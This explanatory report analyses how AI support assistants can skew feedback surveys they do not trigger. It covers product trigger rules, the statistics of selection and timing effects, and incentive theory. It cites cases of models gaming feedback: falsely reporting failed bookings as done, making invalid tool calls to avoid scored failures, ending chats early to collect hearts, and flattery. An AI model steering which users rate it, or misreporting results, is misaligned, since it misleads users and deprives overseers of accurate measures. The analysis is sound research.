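# How an AI system can influence feedback surveys whose timing it does not choose

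## What a fixed trigger rule is and how deployed assistants use one

Companies that deploy AI assistants often measure them with short satisfaction surveys. For example, after a customer finishes chatting with a support bot, a card with five faces appears, and the customer taps one or ignores it. The industry calls the result a customer satisfaction score, or CSAT. In many products, the assistant doesn't choose when the survey appears. The company sets a rule in advance, and software applies it to every conversation. But the rule depends on what happens in the conversation, so the assistant's behavior can affect whether and when the survey appears, and which customers see it.

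One example is Fin, an AI support agent from the software company Intercom. A business that uses Fin turns on the survey in a settings panel and chooses what triggers it: a positive message from the customer, a period of inactivity after Fin has shown an answer, or both. Fin's help documentation gives "Yes, that helped" and "Ok, thanks" as examples of positive messages. After such a message, the software waits 30 seconds in case the customer has a follow-up question, then sends the survey.

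Suppose the business chooses a positive message from the customer as the only trigger. The survey then goes to customers who write "that helped" but not to those who give up and close the window. Fin has no "send survey" action in this set-up, but it can still influence whether a survey is sent, because some of its messages draw a "thanks" more readily than others. Ending an answer with "Did that solve it?" invites the kind of reply that triggers the survey. An answer that sounds complete may do the same, even if it isn't complete.

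### The parts of a trigger rule

A *feedback prompt* is a request for a rating that a product shows its user, such as a one-question satisfaction survey. A *trigger rule* is a fixed rule that determines when a feedback prompt appears. Its *eligibility condition* is what must be true of a user or session before a prompt can appear, such as the user having sent at least one message. Its *firing event* is the recorded event that triggers the prompt, such as a chat closing or someone marking a task resolved. Some rules also include a *random draw*, so that only a fraction of qualifying sessions produce a prompt.

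For a given session *s*, the chance of a prompt is then:

P(prompt in *s*) = E(*s*) × F(*s*) × *p*

Here E(*s*) is 1 if the session meets the eligibility condition and 0 if it doesn't, F(*s*) is 1 if the firing event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *p* is the probability in the random draw (1 if the rule has no draw). An assistant that can't change *p* may still be able to change E or F. Because the terms multiply, a session where either E or F is 0 produces no prompt, however large *p* is. The formula leaves out time. The prompt appears when the firing event happens, plus any delay, so if an assistant makes the event happen earlier, the user has seen less of the conversation when the question appears.

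A *session* is a stretch of interaction that the product counts as one unit, and the product defines when it starts and ends. A session can differ considerably from what a user would call a conversation. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chat agents, a conversation times out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and according to Microsoft's *Analytics overview*, a single conversation can contain several sessions. A user can therefore experience one long exchange that the software counts as two or more sessions. According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, an agent also ends a session when it runs its escalation step, even if the conversation never reaches a human.

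### Five documented rules

The table below lists five rules as their owners documented them at the end of 2026. Two are for products already mentioned, Fin and Copilot Studio. Sher's *Analyze and report on Fin AI Agent CSAT* gives a fuller account of Fin's rule, and Microsoft's *Work with system topics* describes the relevant steps for Copilot Studio. Anthropic's *Settings reference* covers the survey in Claude Code, its coding assistant. *CSAT survey configuration* describes the web chat rule used by Ada, which sells AI customer-service agents. The last row is a support desk run by people at the software company GitLab, whose public handbook describes a rule of the same kind. The two right-hand columns are inferences from how each rule works, since the companies don't sort the inputs this way themselves.

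| Product | Eligibility condition | Firing event | Random draw | Inputs the assistant can affect | Inputs it cannot affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | The session is "eligible", a term the settings entry does not define | Not given in the settings entry | Yes, at an adjustable probability | Possibly eligibility, if it depends on the length or content of the session | The draw |
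| Fin (Sher) | The business has switched the survey on for a supported channel | A positive reply and a short delay, a period of inactivity, or a survey step during handover to a human | None documented | Whether the customer replies positively, goes quiet or needs a human | The delay, the inactivity period, the options the business chose |
| Copilot Studio (Microsoft) | None documented | The conversation reaches the End of Conversation step and the user answers "Yes" to a question about success | None documented | Whether the conversation gets to that step, and how the user feels about the answer by then | The wording of the question, and what follows each reply |
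| Ada web chat (Ada) | The user has sent at least one message, and no suppression rule matches | The user closes the chat, or a human agent leaves it | None documented | When the user feels ready to close, and whether a human joins | The close button, the human agent's departure |
| GitLab support desk (GitLab) | Ticket type, subscription tags and customer organisation | The ticket stays solved for 24 hours with no change of status | None documented | For the human agent: when the ticket becomes "solved", and whether the customer has reason to object | The 24-hour clock, the customer's organisation |

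Copilot Studio puts the most steps between the agent and the rating. Its agents work through "topics", which are prepared blocks of conversation. A user's message can't trigger the End of Conversation topic directly, so another topic has to redirect to it. For example, when a user types "bye", the built-in Goodbye topic has the agent ask whether to end the conversation, and a "Yes" leads to End of Conversation. The agent then asks, "Did that answer your question?" Users who choose "Yes" get the satisfaction question, while those who choose "No" go to the escalation step.

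On the default path, the satisfaction question reaches only people who have just confirmed that the agent answered their question. The product's design creates this filter, even if the agent does nothing to exploit it. Microsoft encourages builders to modify the path, so a particular agent may well differ. An agent can also influence who reaches the question and what mood they are in. It may have some influence over which path the conversation takes, because if the builder has chosen what Microsoft calls generative orchestration, the agent usually picks a topic itself when several match a user's message.

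Fin's rule is less lopsided than the opening example suggests, because businesses can also survey customers who respond negatively. Sher explains that such a customer may go to a human, and that the business can place the survey anywhere in that handover before the human enters. Whether dissatisfied customers see a survey therefore depends a good deal on how each business has configured its workflow. Positive replies still have a special role, because a second one can reopen the rating. If the customer asks more questions and then sends another positive message, such as "thanks", Fin's software sends the same survey again to let the customer change the rating, including a poor one.

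Software has to judge whether "ok, thanks" counts as positive feedback. If the model that writes the answers also made that judgement, it would have a second, more direct influence on the event that triggers the survey.

The assistant's influence over the survey trigger varies across Ada's chat, email and phone products. In web chat, the user closes the window, and the agent can only make that more or less likely. For email, the survey goes out after 72 hours without activity in the thread, according to Ada's *CSAT configuration*. On the phone, according to Ada's *Voice CSAT configuration*, the agent asks whether the caller needs anything else and, if not, asks permission to text a survey link. When the agent asks the first question and how it words the second could both affect who receives a link.

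Ada's web chat also has suppression rules, which hide the survey from users whose stored variables match a pattern. The company's example is a variable that records a failed handoff to a human. A business might reasonably want this, since a customer who never reached a human would be rating the wait rather than the AI agent. But the rule also removes some of the worst experiences from the ratings, and if the agent's own actions set such a variable, the agent also influences who is eligible for the survey.

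The voice-agent company PolyAI goes a step further than Ada by telling developers, in its set-up instructions, to put the survey inside the function that the agent uses to end a call. The agent still has no separate survey command, but it starts the survey whenever it decides to hang up.

In Claude Code, whether a survey appears depends mostly on the random draw. Sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry have a built-in rate of 0.005, or about one prompt in every 200 eligible sessions. Elsewhere, Anthropic sets the rate remotely, unless a user or organisation has put its own number between 0 and 1 in a settings file. The draw can serve as a safeguard because it doesn't depend on how the session went. But the rate can be stored in a file on the user's machine, and Claude Code can edit files, so the assistant could change the rate unless something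 keeps it from writing to that file.

Claude Code has a separate feature that lets Claude draft feedback and queue it for the user to review. By default, a card appears when Claude does so, up to three times in a session. Claude therefore chooses the timing of these cards, which it does not do for the session survey.

GitLab's documented rule doesn't involve an AI, but the same analysis applies to its support staff. The survey goes out only after a ticket has stayed solved for 24 hours in a row. If the customer objects before then, the reply is likely to change the ticket's status, so an engineer who marks a ticket solved too early gains little unless the customer stays quiet for a day. An AI agent with permission to set ticket status would be in the same position.

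Human agents sometimes have more control over survey timing than this. In May 2026, a customer of the support-software company Zendesk complained on its forum that agents could no longer send the survey by hand after a move to a newer chat product. In the post, *Allow agents to manually trigger CSAT during Messaging conversations*, lpires (2026) wrote that the older product had let agents send it at the beginning, middle or end of a conversation, whichever was "most appropriate". A fixed trigger rule removes that choice, but the agent can still affect the events that the rule depends on.

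Some rules give an assistant much less opportunity to influence a survey. According to *CSAT in Copilot* by Moveworks, which sells a workplace assistant, the company surveys employees who have used its bot in the previous eight days, but no employee gets more than one survey in 180 days. Saying "thanks" or closing a chat doesn't trigger the survey. The bot can still slightly affect who is eligible by influencing whether an employee comes back to it within the eight days, but any one message is only weakly linked to any one rating.

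All of this comes from product documentation, which can show only where influence is possible. It contains no evidence that Fin, Claude Code, Ada's agents or anything built in Copilot Studio influences its own surveys.

### What companies do with the ratings

Whether an assistant is under any pressure to steer depends on how the ratings are used. In its design guidance for AI products that request feedback, Microsoft recommends using the answers to measure performance, make deployment decisions, and train the system. The same guidance lists a sampling strategy that biases the data as a common pitfall, and the problem in this report is an example of it.

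A rating on a dashboard affects the agent only through the people who read it. Copilot Studio's analytics page, for example, shows an average out of 5 across the sessions in which users answered the survey. A manager who sees the average fall might rewrite the agent's instructions, check the average again a month later, and keep the new version if it has gone up. If the new instructions tell the agent to check that the customer is happy before closing, and the survey follows a positive reply, the change may affect service quality and, whether or not the manager intended it, who receives the survey. This process is slow, and a person who reads transcripts along with the average has a fair chance of noticing.

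Choosing which version of an assistant to ship can also reward a habit that nobody trained. Suppose a company tries two versions on live customers and keeps the one with the higher average rating. Neither version learns from the ratings. But one happens to prompt satisfied customers to say "thanks", which triggers the survey, while frustrated customers leave without getting one. Its ratings then come from a happier group, and the company may ship it for that reason. The strength of this effect depends on how many versions the company compares and how heavily it weighs the survey against other evidence.

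The most direct use of survey ratings is as a training reward, a number that a training procedure adjusts the model to increase. Training will then tend to reinforce whatever the model did before high ratings, and the procedure has no built-in way to distinguish a better answer from a survey that reached a more satisfied user. This can happen without the model knowing that a survey exists, as long as its behaviour varies enough, over enough sessions, for the procedure to pick up the correlation with ratings.

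Anthropic rules out this last use for the Claude Code survey. The survey's question is "How is Claude doing this session?", and according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, an answer records only the rating. A second, optional question asks whether Anthropic may look at the transcript. The company states that responses to the survey, including shared transcripts, "cannot be used to train our AI models", and it describes the rating as a simple measure of product satisfaction. If Anthropic keeps to that policy, no training run can reward Claude for changing this survey's results. The ratings can still appear on a dashboard or count in a release decision, so the two weaker kinds of pressure remain.

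A company may use responses from different surveys differently. Anthropic also ran a research survey called Anthropic Interviewer, and it says it will use responses from sessions completed in December 2025 to improve its models, among other purposes. The documentation for Fin, Copilot Studio and Ada describes reports for the businesses that run the agents. Based on that description, the ratings put pressure on the agents through managers' choices. That pressure would be much stronger if any of the vendors also used the ratings as a training reward.

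## How influence over the trigger changes the score

A company's average survey rating includes only the sessions in which the user answered. In the other sessions, called *silent sessions*, the prompt never appeared or the user ignored it, so the user's opinion was not recorded. If an assistant's behaviour affects which sessions are silent, the average can rise without any user giving a higher rating.

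### The arithmetic of missing ratings

Let Y be the rating a user would give a session if they received the survey and answered it. Let T be 1 if the session gets a rating and 0 otherwise. E with square brackets denotes an average and is unrelated to the eligibility condition E(*s*). The *full score* is E[Y], the average over all sessions. The *observed score* is E[Y | T = 1], the average over rated sessions.

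Two facts connect them. Because T is either 0 or 1, the product YT keeps the ratings from answered sessions and turns the rest into zeros, so:

E[YT] = E[Y | T = 1] × P(T = 1)

By the definition of covariance:

Cov(Y, T) = E[YT] − E[Y] × P(T = 1)

Putting the first line into the second and dividing by P(T = 1) gives:

E[Y | T = 1] = E[Y] + Cov(Y, T) / P(T = 1)

The observed score is the full score plus a correction. The correction is positive if happy users are more likely to give a rating, negative if unhappy users are, and zero if satisfaction is uncorrelated with giving a rating. For a given covariance, the correction is larger when fewer sessions get a rating.

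Suppose users would give a 5 in 70% of sessions and a 2 in the other 30%. The full score is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1. Now suppose 60% of the good sessions produce a rating, but only 20% of the bad ones do. Out of every 1,000 sessions, the company collects 420 fives and 60 twos, which average 4.625, even though no answer has improved. The formula gives the same figure, since dividing the covariance (0.252) by the share of sessions with a rating (0.48) gives 0.525, which is added to 4.1. To get the same rise from better service, the company would have to raise the share of good sessions from 70% to 87.5%, which means fixing more than half of the bad ones.

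The two rates, 60% and 20%, affect the observed score only through their ratio. If the software also randomly selected one in every 200 sessions that would otherwise have shown the survey, the rates would drop to 0.3% and 0.1%, but the observed score would still be 4.625. So random selection doesn't correct for a rule that already favours happy users. It protects the score only where the other conditions for showing the survey don't depend on how the session went.

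Some of the gap would exist whatever the assistant did, since annoyed customers may ignore surveys or be especially keen to fill them in. A *selection effect* is a change in the observed score caused by which sessions or users get the survey. If bad sessions produced a rating 40% of the time under last month's version of the assistant and 20% of the time under the new version, the observed score rose from 4.33 to 4.625, and the 0.29 increase comes entirely from selection.

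### The moment of the question

So far we have assumed that each session has one rating, but the rating can depend on when the user is asked. A customer who has just read that a refund is on its way might give a 5, then a 2 three days later when no money has arrived. A *moment effect* is a change in the observed score caused by when in a session the user is asked.

To keep it apart from selection, fix a reference moment that the assistant can't affect, such as a week after the session, and let Y₀ be the rating the user would give then. Let Y₁ be the rating the user gives when the prompt actually appears. Then:

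observed score = E[Y₀] + Cov(Y₀, T) / P(T = 1) + E[Y₁ − Y₀ | T = 1]

The last term is the average difference between the ratings people gave and the ratings they would have given later. In the example, bad sessions make up 12.5% of the ratings. If half of the users in those sessions see the survey before they discover the problem and give a 5 where they would later give a 2, the observed score rises by another 0.19, to about 4.81. A company could measure this difference by surveying the same people again a week later. Selection needs a different check because it leaves out people who never gave a first rating.

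Training on user feedback can teach a model to hide failures that users can't see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative feedback from users played by another model. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through. In other cases it tried to talk the user out of the trip or carried on as if it hadn't tried to book.

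The false claim earned good feedback because users responded before they could find out it was false. This shows that early feedback can reward a false report of success. It doesn't show a system changing a survey's timing, because the model in this experiment had no control over when users gave feedback. An assistant that could also make the survey appear earlier would have a second way to widen the gap between its score and the actual result.

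### The path that stays open

Researchers who study incentives often draw the situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a set of boxes joined by arrows, in which one box is the agent's decision and another is the objective. For a survey under a fixed rule, the main path is:

action → session events → trigger → observed rating → objective

The session events include closing the chat, the customer's "thanks" and the ticket's change of status. A second path, the one the company wants the assistant to use, runs from the action to the quality of the answer, then to the observed rating and the objective. If the assistant could send the survey itself, there would also be an arrow directly from the action to the trigger.

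Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for whether such a diagram leaves room for an *instrumental control incentive*, meaning an incentive to influence some variable because doing so raises the objective. Their definition compares two averages. One is the objective the agent gets when it acts optimally. The other is the objective it would get if variable X alone changed, to the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while everything else the agent affects stayed the same:

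E[U with X as under *d*] ≠ E[U]

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, its expected objective would change if X alone took the value it would have had under a different decision. For a survey, the test keeps the answer fixed and changes only whether the prompt appears, to whatever would have happened if the answer had ended with "Did that solve it?" If this changes the expected objective, the agent has an incentive to influence the trigger.

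Checking this directly requires knowing all the probabilities, but Everitt and colleagues prove a simpler criterion that uses only the arrows. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the objective. Removing the "ask now" action deletes only the arrow from the decision straight to the trigger. The path through session events remains, so the diagram still admits an incentive on both the session events and the trigger.

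If the diagram contains no path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities are. A path makes an incentive possible, but a particular product may still have none, for example because nothing the assistant writes changes how often people reply. The diagram is therefore better for ruling out an incentive than for proving one. A company can rule out the incentive by removing any arrow on the path, for instance by using a trigger that doesn't depend on session events or a training objective that doesn't use the ratings.

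Everitt and colleagues show the second kind of cut with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system can have an incentive to change opinions. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, which removes the path through changed opinions. Later work on path-specific objectives develops this idea.

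Their definition leaves out side effects. An assistant whose objective doesn't depend on ratings might still end sessions early and so change who gets a survey, but the definition doesn't count this as an incentive. The method also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and they note that such diagrams handle changing causal relationships poorly. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues for models that track how a system's outputs alter a user's state over time, and how that state produces what the company measures. Such a model could describe how a customer loses patience over ten messages, which a single arrow in a diagram cannot.

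### How the objective adds up the ratings

The direction in which an objective pushes an assistant depends on how it combines ratings and how it treats unrated sessions, so the assistant's developer can't tell the direction from the arrows. The table uses the earlier example, per 1,000 sessions, to compare the effect of all bad sessions going unrated with the effect of every session getting a rating.

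| Objective | At the start | Bad sessions go silent | Every session gets a rating | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of answered ratings | 4.625 | 5.0 | 4.1 | Avoid ratings from anyone likely to score below the current mean |
| Number of positive ratings | 420 | 420 | 700 | Collect as many ratings as possible, since bad ones cost nothing |
| Sum of ratings from 1 to 5, silence counts as 0 | 2,220 | 2,100 | 4,100 | Get a rating from everyone, even unhappy users |
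| Sum of ratings minus 3, silence counts as 0 | 780 | 840 | 1,100 | Get ratings from happy users and avoid unhappy ones |

When the score is a mean, a new rating raises it only if the rating is higher than the current average. At an average of 4.625, even a 4 lowers the score. The score is therefore highest when only a few delighted customers give ratings, which a manager would notice if the dashboard also showed how many people had answered.

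When the score is a count of positive ratings, failed attempts to collect one don't lower it, so extra chances are worth having even if most fail. Their timing also matters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Meta trained a chatbot on Love reactions, which users often give at the end of a conversation, the most heavily optimised version began ending conversations unnecessarily.

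The last two rows both score silence as zero, but they favour different behaviour because zero sits at a different place on each scale. If the lowest rating is worth 1 point, any rating scores higher than silence, whereas a bad rating worth −1 scores lower. A company could therefore change the incentive a good deal by assigning different numbers to the same five faces.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a system that deliberately uses this threshold. Cursor is a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by suggesting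 an edit only when *p* is above 25%.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so if the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. Nearly all of the rise in the rate could have come from withholding suggestions that nobody would have accepted. Cursor wanted this because bad suggestions interrupt people. But if an AI system kept surveys from reaching unhappy customers, its average score would rise in the same way while those customers stayed unhappy.

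Many training procedures discard sessions without a rating instead of assigning them a value, which comes close to optimising the mean rating. These procedures often compare each reward with the average, then make above-average behaviour more likely and below-average behaviour less likely. A discarded session changes nothing, just like a session with exactly average reward, so the system does better by avoiding a rating whenever that rating would probably be below average.

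Cursor had this problem in production with Composer, its coding agent, which it trains on users' reactions to its work rather than on a survey. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company originally threw out examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples.

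Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from its edits and it faced no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. In both cases, the model changed which pieces of work received a score. These cases are the closest evidence from a live product that training can produce selection effects, though customer surveys arrive later and less often than the signals Cursor used.

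### How far ahead the training looks

An incentive in a diagram changes an assistant's behaviour only if some process adjusts the assistant in response to ratings. The effect depends partly on how far back that process assigns credit. Suppose the assistant sends six messages in a support conversation that ends with a rating of 5. If training credits all six, it can reinforce an early message that set up a cheerful ending, even if that message did nothing else useful.

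In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the same concept of a control incentive to prove that an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises total reward over many steps, has control incentives on the current state and reward and on all later ones. In their alternative, an overseer judges in advance how useful each action looks for the future, and training ignores what happens afterwards. The agent then has control incentives only for the current step.

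In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that made the second step trivial. The model trained with the short-sighted method didn't do this, and its code did better on a separate set of good tests. An assistant that shapes the conditions of its own survey has a similar opportunity, since an early step affects how a later one is evaluated.

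Rewarding messages one at a time reduces this opportunity but doesn't remove it. A single message that ends with "Did that solve it?" may be enough to draw the "thanks" that triggers a survey, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't stop tricks that take only one step. The reward for each message also has to be independent of what happens later, which it isn't if a company copies the final survey rating onto every message. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, multi-step tricks could return when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes.

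Some newer methods learn from the user's next message instead of a survey, but they also get no feedback from some sessions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the user's follow-up to work out which parts of the previous answer to make more or less likely. If the user doesn't reply, there is no update. In one dataset, about 6,000 of roughly 20,000 conversations contained only a prompt and an answer, so the researchers trained on the other 14,000. Other models had written the answers in those logs, so the model in training had no influence over which users replied. If a company used the method live, an answer that ended the conversation would teach the model nothing, whether the user left satisfied or gave up.

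Users' replies also change as a conversation goes on. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort user messages from more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while about 27% asked the assistant to try again with a correction or clarification. After the fifth turn, the share asking for another try was 83%. People with difficult problems may have longer conversations, which would be a selection effect, or people may become more critical as a conversation goes on, which would be a timing effect. The percentages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. In both cases, a system that learns from replies receives a different mix of feedback depending on how long its conversations last.

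### When selection brings back a hidden incentive

Training that optimises only one step ahead can still be part of a larger process that optimises further ahead. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this in learning systems that change their own future data, such as a news recommender that drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The learning method *reveals* the incentive if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. A present incentive that the method doesn't reveal is *hidden*. The test from Everitt and colleagues finds incentives that could be present.

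Krueger and colleagues built two very small problems to detect the difference. In the first, the system predicts two random numbers. The best guess for each is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step. In the second, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next round. The researchers set the learning algorithm to optimize only the present round's score, so an agent that behaved as intended would defect.

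The ordinary short-sighted learners behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. With large populations, the learners often began to sacrifice present reward for future reward, although the reward had not changed. Learners that happened to do this had higher scores when they were compared, so more copies of them survived.

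One proposed mechanism is that the outer process can judge results over a longer period than each learner does. Another is that it can pick up a correlation, because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time and is receiving the benefit. The second mechanism doesn't need a population. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore future rewards. Short-sighted training therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior.

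They also simulated a news recommender whose recommendations changed both who used the service and what interested those users. The change in who stays resembles a selection effect. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests drifted further. At the same level of accuracy, however, population-based training produced larger shifts than training without it only when accuracy was above 60%, and smaller shifts below that.

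To counter this, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that when one learner gave up reward now for more later, the later reward mostly went to another. This worked well in the two small problems but not in the recommender. The models were tiny, and the researchers had designed each environment so that learners could shift the data, so the results show that the effect can happen but not how often it happens in products.

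A company that keeps releasing whichever assistant has the highest survey average is running a slow version of the same outer process. Suppose version A has the 60% and 20% rating rates from before, while version B makes 75% of its sessions good and gets ratings from half of its sessions regardless of quality. B is better, with a full score of 4.25 against A's 4.1, but the company releases A because its survey average is 4.625 and B's is 4.25.

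The pressure is weaker when ratings are scarce. In this example, a company would need about 1,500 ratings per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 at the usual 5% significance level. That takes around 3,200 sessions per version if 48% produce a rating. If a random draw shows the survey in only one of 200 cases, it takes more than 600,000 sessions per version, so a company with a few thousand conversations a month would mostly be choosing between versions based on noise.

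User feedback can weigh heavily in the choice of which version of a model to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users in April 2025 and looked at measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI released the update because those users had responded well, even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Days later, it began withdrawing the update because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Thumbs data had also served as a reward signal in training, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of choosing between versions. It also concerned the content of the model's responses rather than the timing of requests for ratings.

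### Influence without awareness

In most of the products described so far, the documentation doesn't suggest that the model is given the trigger rule, and the model may never be told that a rating came in. One might therefore object that an assistant can't steer a survey it has no information about.

But training on ratings reinforces whatever behavior tends to precede high ones, whether or not the model knows about the survey. Choosing between model versions by their average ratings similarly favors the versions that show more of that behavior.

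In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each agent's policy was a single number that set its chance of defecting. A single number can't contain a belief about the next round or a plan for it, yet the population still moved towards cooperation. Composer is a far more capable model and may well represent something about its training, but a system that discards failed examples would favour broken tool calls even if Composer represented nothing about its training.

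A model's own account of its reasoning also does not settle whether it intends anything. Williams and colleagues let their trained models write private notes before answering. Some notes looked like deliberate manipulation. More often, training had distorted the reasoning to justify whatever had been rewarded, so the harmful answer appeared good for the user.

The objection holds for an assistant that nobody trains, selects or instructs on the basis of ratings. Such an assistant may change the observed score by accident, but nothing pushes it to do so.

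Knowing about an incentive doesn't necessarily change behaviour either. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 tasks and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing the resources the models actually received did raise success on the hardest group of tasks, from 60% to 100%. The study measured task success, not attempts to influence ratings, so it bears on the objection only indirectly.

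Knowing what triggers the survey could still matter a great deal for an assistant instructed to keep customer satisfaction high. If it can read the product's documentation, it could work out that a "thanks" triggers the survey and act on that in its first conversation, without first learning from thousands of ratings.

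## Ending a session early or keeping it open

Under many trigger rules, the survey appears when the conversation ends. The assistant can help end the conversation sooner by saying goodbye, leaving out its usual follow-up question or, in a few products, closing the chat itself. It can also give the user a reason to stay. Either way, it changes what the user has experienced just before the survey appears.

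### The arithmetic of stopping

Suppose each exchange, meaning one question and one answer, has a 50% chance of succeeding, whatever happened before it. The user leaves after the first success or after four failures. In 16 typical sessions, eight end after one exchange, four after two, and two after three. The last two reach a fourth exchange, which succeeds in one of them. So 15 of the 16 sessions, or 93.75%, end with a successful exchange, but only 15 of the 30 exchanges (8 + 8 + 6 + 8) succeed.

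If users rate a session by its last exchange, this assistant gets a good rating 93.75% of the time, even though its answers work only half the time. This is a moment effect, and it can occur even when everyone is honest.

The figure also depends on how long users keep trying. With a limit of *n* exchanges, the last one is good in 1 − 0.5ⁿ of sessions, which is 75% for two exchanges and 98.4% for six. An assistant could therefore raise its score, without getting any better at answering, by ending sessions promptly after a success or keeping them open after a failure.

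Counting every exchange, instead of only the last, removes the distortion in this example. Let Xᵢ be 1 if exchange *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails, let *p* be the chance of success, and let N be the number of exchanges in the session. Whether exchange *i* takes place at all depends only on the exchanges before it, and those carry no information about whether *i* will succeed. So the expected number of successes at position *i* is:

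p × P(N ≥ i)

Adding this up over all positions gives:

E[number of successes] = p × E[N]

Statisticians call this Wald's identity. Here E[N] is 1.875, so the expected number of successes per session is 0.9375, and dividing that by E[N] gives 0.5. The stopping rule changes the number of exchanges but not the share that succeed.

The identity requires exchanges to be independent with the same chance of success, and the decision to stop can't depend on the outcomes of later exchanges. The table shows what happens when either condition fails. In every row, half of all first exchanges succeed.

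| When the session ends | Last exchange good | Average of each session's success rate | All exchanges pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always after four exchanges | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| At the first success, or after four | 94% | 68% | 50% |
| The same, but half the users have easy problems (90% success) and half have hard ones (10%) | 67% | 57% | 30% |
| Just before an exchange that would fail, or after four | 75% | 65% | 73% |

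In the third row, users with hard problems need more attempts, so they contribute about three times as many exchanges as users with easy ones. Pooling now makes the assistant look worse than it does on a typical user's first question. In the last row, the assistant can predict that its next answer would fail and ends the conversation first. Pooling can't correct for that, because the failures never happen. This scenario is plausible because a user who writes "now for the difficult part" is telling the assistant that the next question will probably be hard.

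The middle column matters because some users may judge the whole conversation, not just its end. Even with these users, stopping at the first success raises the score from 50% to 68%, because short sessions contain only successes and the failures are concentrated in a few long ones.

A survey at the end of a chat collects one rating per session, so the company has no ratings of individual exchanges to combine. Training on these session ratings can then reward the AI system for ending a chat when a high rating is likely, a problem related to what reinforcement-learning researchers call termination bias.

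### Meta's chatbot and the goodbye

The closest known case of a deployed assistant learning to end conversations for the sake of feedback comes from Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do so for about one message in 1,000. Han and colleagues chose this signal over the thumbs-up partly because it better predicted whether new users would come back. A 10-percentage-point rise in a user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

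They first trained a reward model, a smaller language model that reads up to ten turns of a conversation and estimates the probability that the latest reply will get a heart. They trained it on a million examples from real use, over-representing hearts so that 10% of the examples had one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried those versions on users.

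Han and colleagues then used the reward model to train three versions of a larger model, Llama3-70B. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidate replies, and training pushed it towards the highest-scoring one. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, each scored by a separate reward model, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

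| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts per prompt | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?" In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye every time.

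The cause was in the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often use the heart to close a conversation that has gone well. As in the stopping example, a goodbye in the old logs was mostly a sign that the user had got what they came for, and the reward model could detect the goodbye more easily than the user's satisfaction. Once training rewarded goodbyes directly, the chatbot produced them in conversations that had barely begun.

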